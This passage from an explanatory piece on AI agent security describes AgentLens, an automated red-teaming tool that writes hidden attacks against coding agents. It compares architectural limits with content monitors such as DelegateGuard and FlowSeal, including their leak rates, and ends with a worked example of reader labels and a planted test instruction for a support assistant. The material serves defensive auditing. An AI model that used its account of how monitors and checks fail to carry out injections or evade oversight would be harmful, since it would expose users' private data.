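1. It reads the agent's code and configuration and draws a graph of its components, with arrows showing which ones call or send data to others.
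2. It marks possible weaknesses on the graph, using public vulnerability reports and its own scan of the code. It also marks the agent's existing safeguards.
3. It looks for paths from places where outside text can enter to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and removes duplicates.
4. For each path, a language model writes an attack and hides it in a realistic task of up to five turns.
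5. It runs the agent with its safeguards on and checks whether the harm occurred. Security experts then review the result.

The researchers ran AgentLens on five popular coding agents: Aider, Cline, Goose, MetaGPT and Roo-Code. It found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which are now in the public CVE catalogue. Each agent took about 40 minutes to audit.

In Langflow, a tool for building agents, the code scanner Agent Audit by Zhang and colleagues found no vulnerabilities that the researchers could confirm, while AgentLens found 11. Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy passwords in test files. On Aider, Agent Audit found three vulnerabilities and AgentLens found eight.

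Some confirmed vulnerabilities don't let an outsider take over the agent. In one Aider case, a project file listed an internal cloud address as the source of some documentation, and Aider requested the address without checking where it led. The tester had also asked Aider to fetch the address, and Aider asks the user to confirm before fetching a page. The test proves that a check is missing, but an outsider would still need the user's cooperation to exploit this.

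AgentLens can also miss real problems. On OpenClaw, it found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most two when working alone, so the graph and the test runs clearly helped. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws remain in the other agents. All five agents tested were coding agents, so AgentLens may do better or worse on an office assistant.

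A capability audit and AgentLens therefore work well together. The audit can supply suspected combinations to test. A successful attack is strong evidence that a combination needs fixing soon, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Architecture or content

The strongest argument for fixing an agent's architecture is that the protection works even when nobody recognises the attack. If an agent has no outbound channel, an attacker can't use it to send data out, however clever the attack is and whichever model the company uses next year. But this requires a complete inventory and software that enforces the limits correctly. The shop's first inventory left out remote images, so it listed "none" under outbound channels when data could still leave through them.

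The argument for inspecting content is that architecture alone can't separate proper use of a channel from improper use. Even information-flow labels may not help if a legitimate message and a leak draw on the same data. For example, a useful review of a secret software flaw has to draw on its details. In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, a monitor based on such labels had the same 20% leak rate as DelegateGuard.

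They also tested a monitor that read every outgoing message and blocked any that contained the secret. It stopped all the leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their ordinary tasks, because the monitor also blocked messages that were supposed to contain private data, such as a contract summary for the user who had asked for it. Real monitors would probably make more mistakes, since this one only had to find a known marker, while a real secret can be reworded.

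The researchers recommend using DelegateGuard for authority and inspecting content only where outsiders can read the output. In their tests, that would have meant inspecting the public code-review comments but not the content of the other four workflows. This would probably have prevented most of the wrongly blocked messages.

FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, similarly combines the two approaches. Fixed rules track which records are private and intercept every attempt to write or share something. When the rules require a judgement about content, a separate model compares the private records with the proposed output. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker can't influence its output by presenting the request as harmless teamwork.

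In tests with eight attacks, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of private items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% with the best of the other defences. The tests left out prompt injection, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker took control of the agent.

The case for architectural limits is stronger when a single failure would be intolerable, because no one knows how often a determined attacker will get past a content check. But an agent that must read strangers' text, use private data and send messages can't give up any of these capabilities, so some inspection of content or data flow is necessary. The audit should come first, since it shows which channels need inspecting.

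### Tracking who may read the support assistant's suggestions

Until the release that limits `query_customers`, the shop can use reader labels to address its open finding. Its developers label each customer's record as readable by that customer and by staff. The program running the assistant combines the labels of everything the model has read and attaches the result to the suggested answer. The developers also add a "Use this answer" button to the staff screen, which works only if the customer on the ticket is allowed to read everything the model read.

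At first, the button hardly ever works. The assistant searches the staff wiki in most sessions, and the developers have labelled the whole wiki as staff-only. They therefore label its pages separately, so that only the page with the refund limit is restricted. For a ticket from customer A, the results are now:

| What the assistant read, besides the ticket | Who may read the suggestion | Does the button work? |
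|---|---|---|
| A's record and the returns policy | A and staff | Yes |
| A's record and B's record | Staff | No |
| A's record and the refund limit | Staff | No |

The auditor plants an instruction in a dummy ticket and, in case the model ignores it, also makes the program look up an invented second customer. The button stays disabled even when the suggestion doesn't mention that customer. Because of this over-tainting, staff will sometimes have to write a harmless reply themselves. They could still copy another customer's address by hand, but they can no longer send it with one careless click.

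The labels don't protect against a ticket that falsely says the courier has confirmed a loss. The assistant may repeat the claim in a note that staff are allowed to read. The auditor records this as a separate risk, and the shop tells staff to check the courier's tracking page before refunding a missing parcel.
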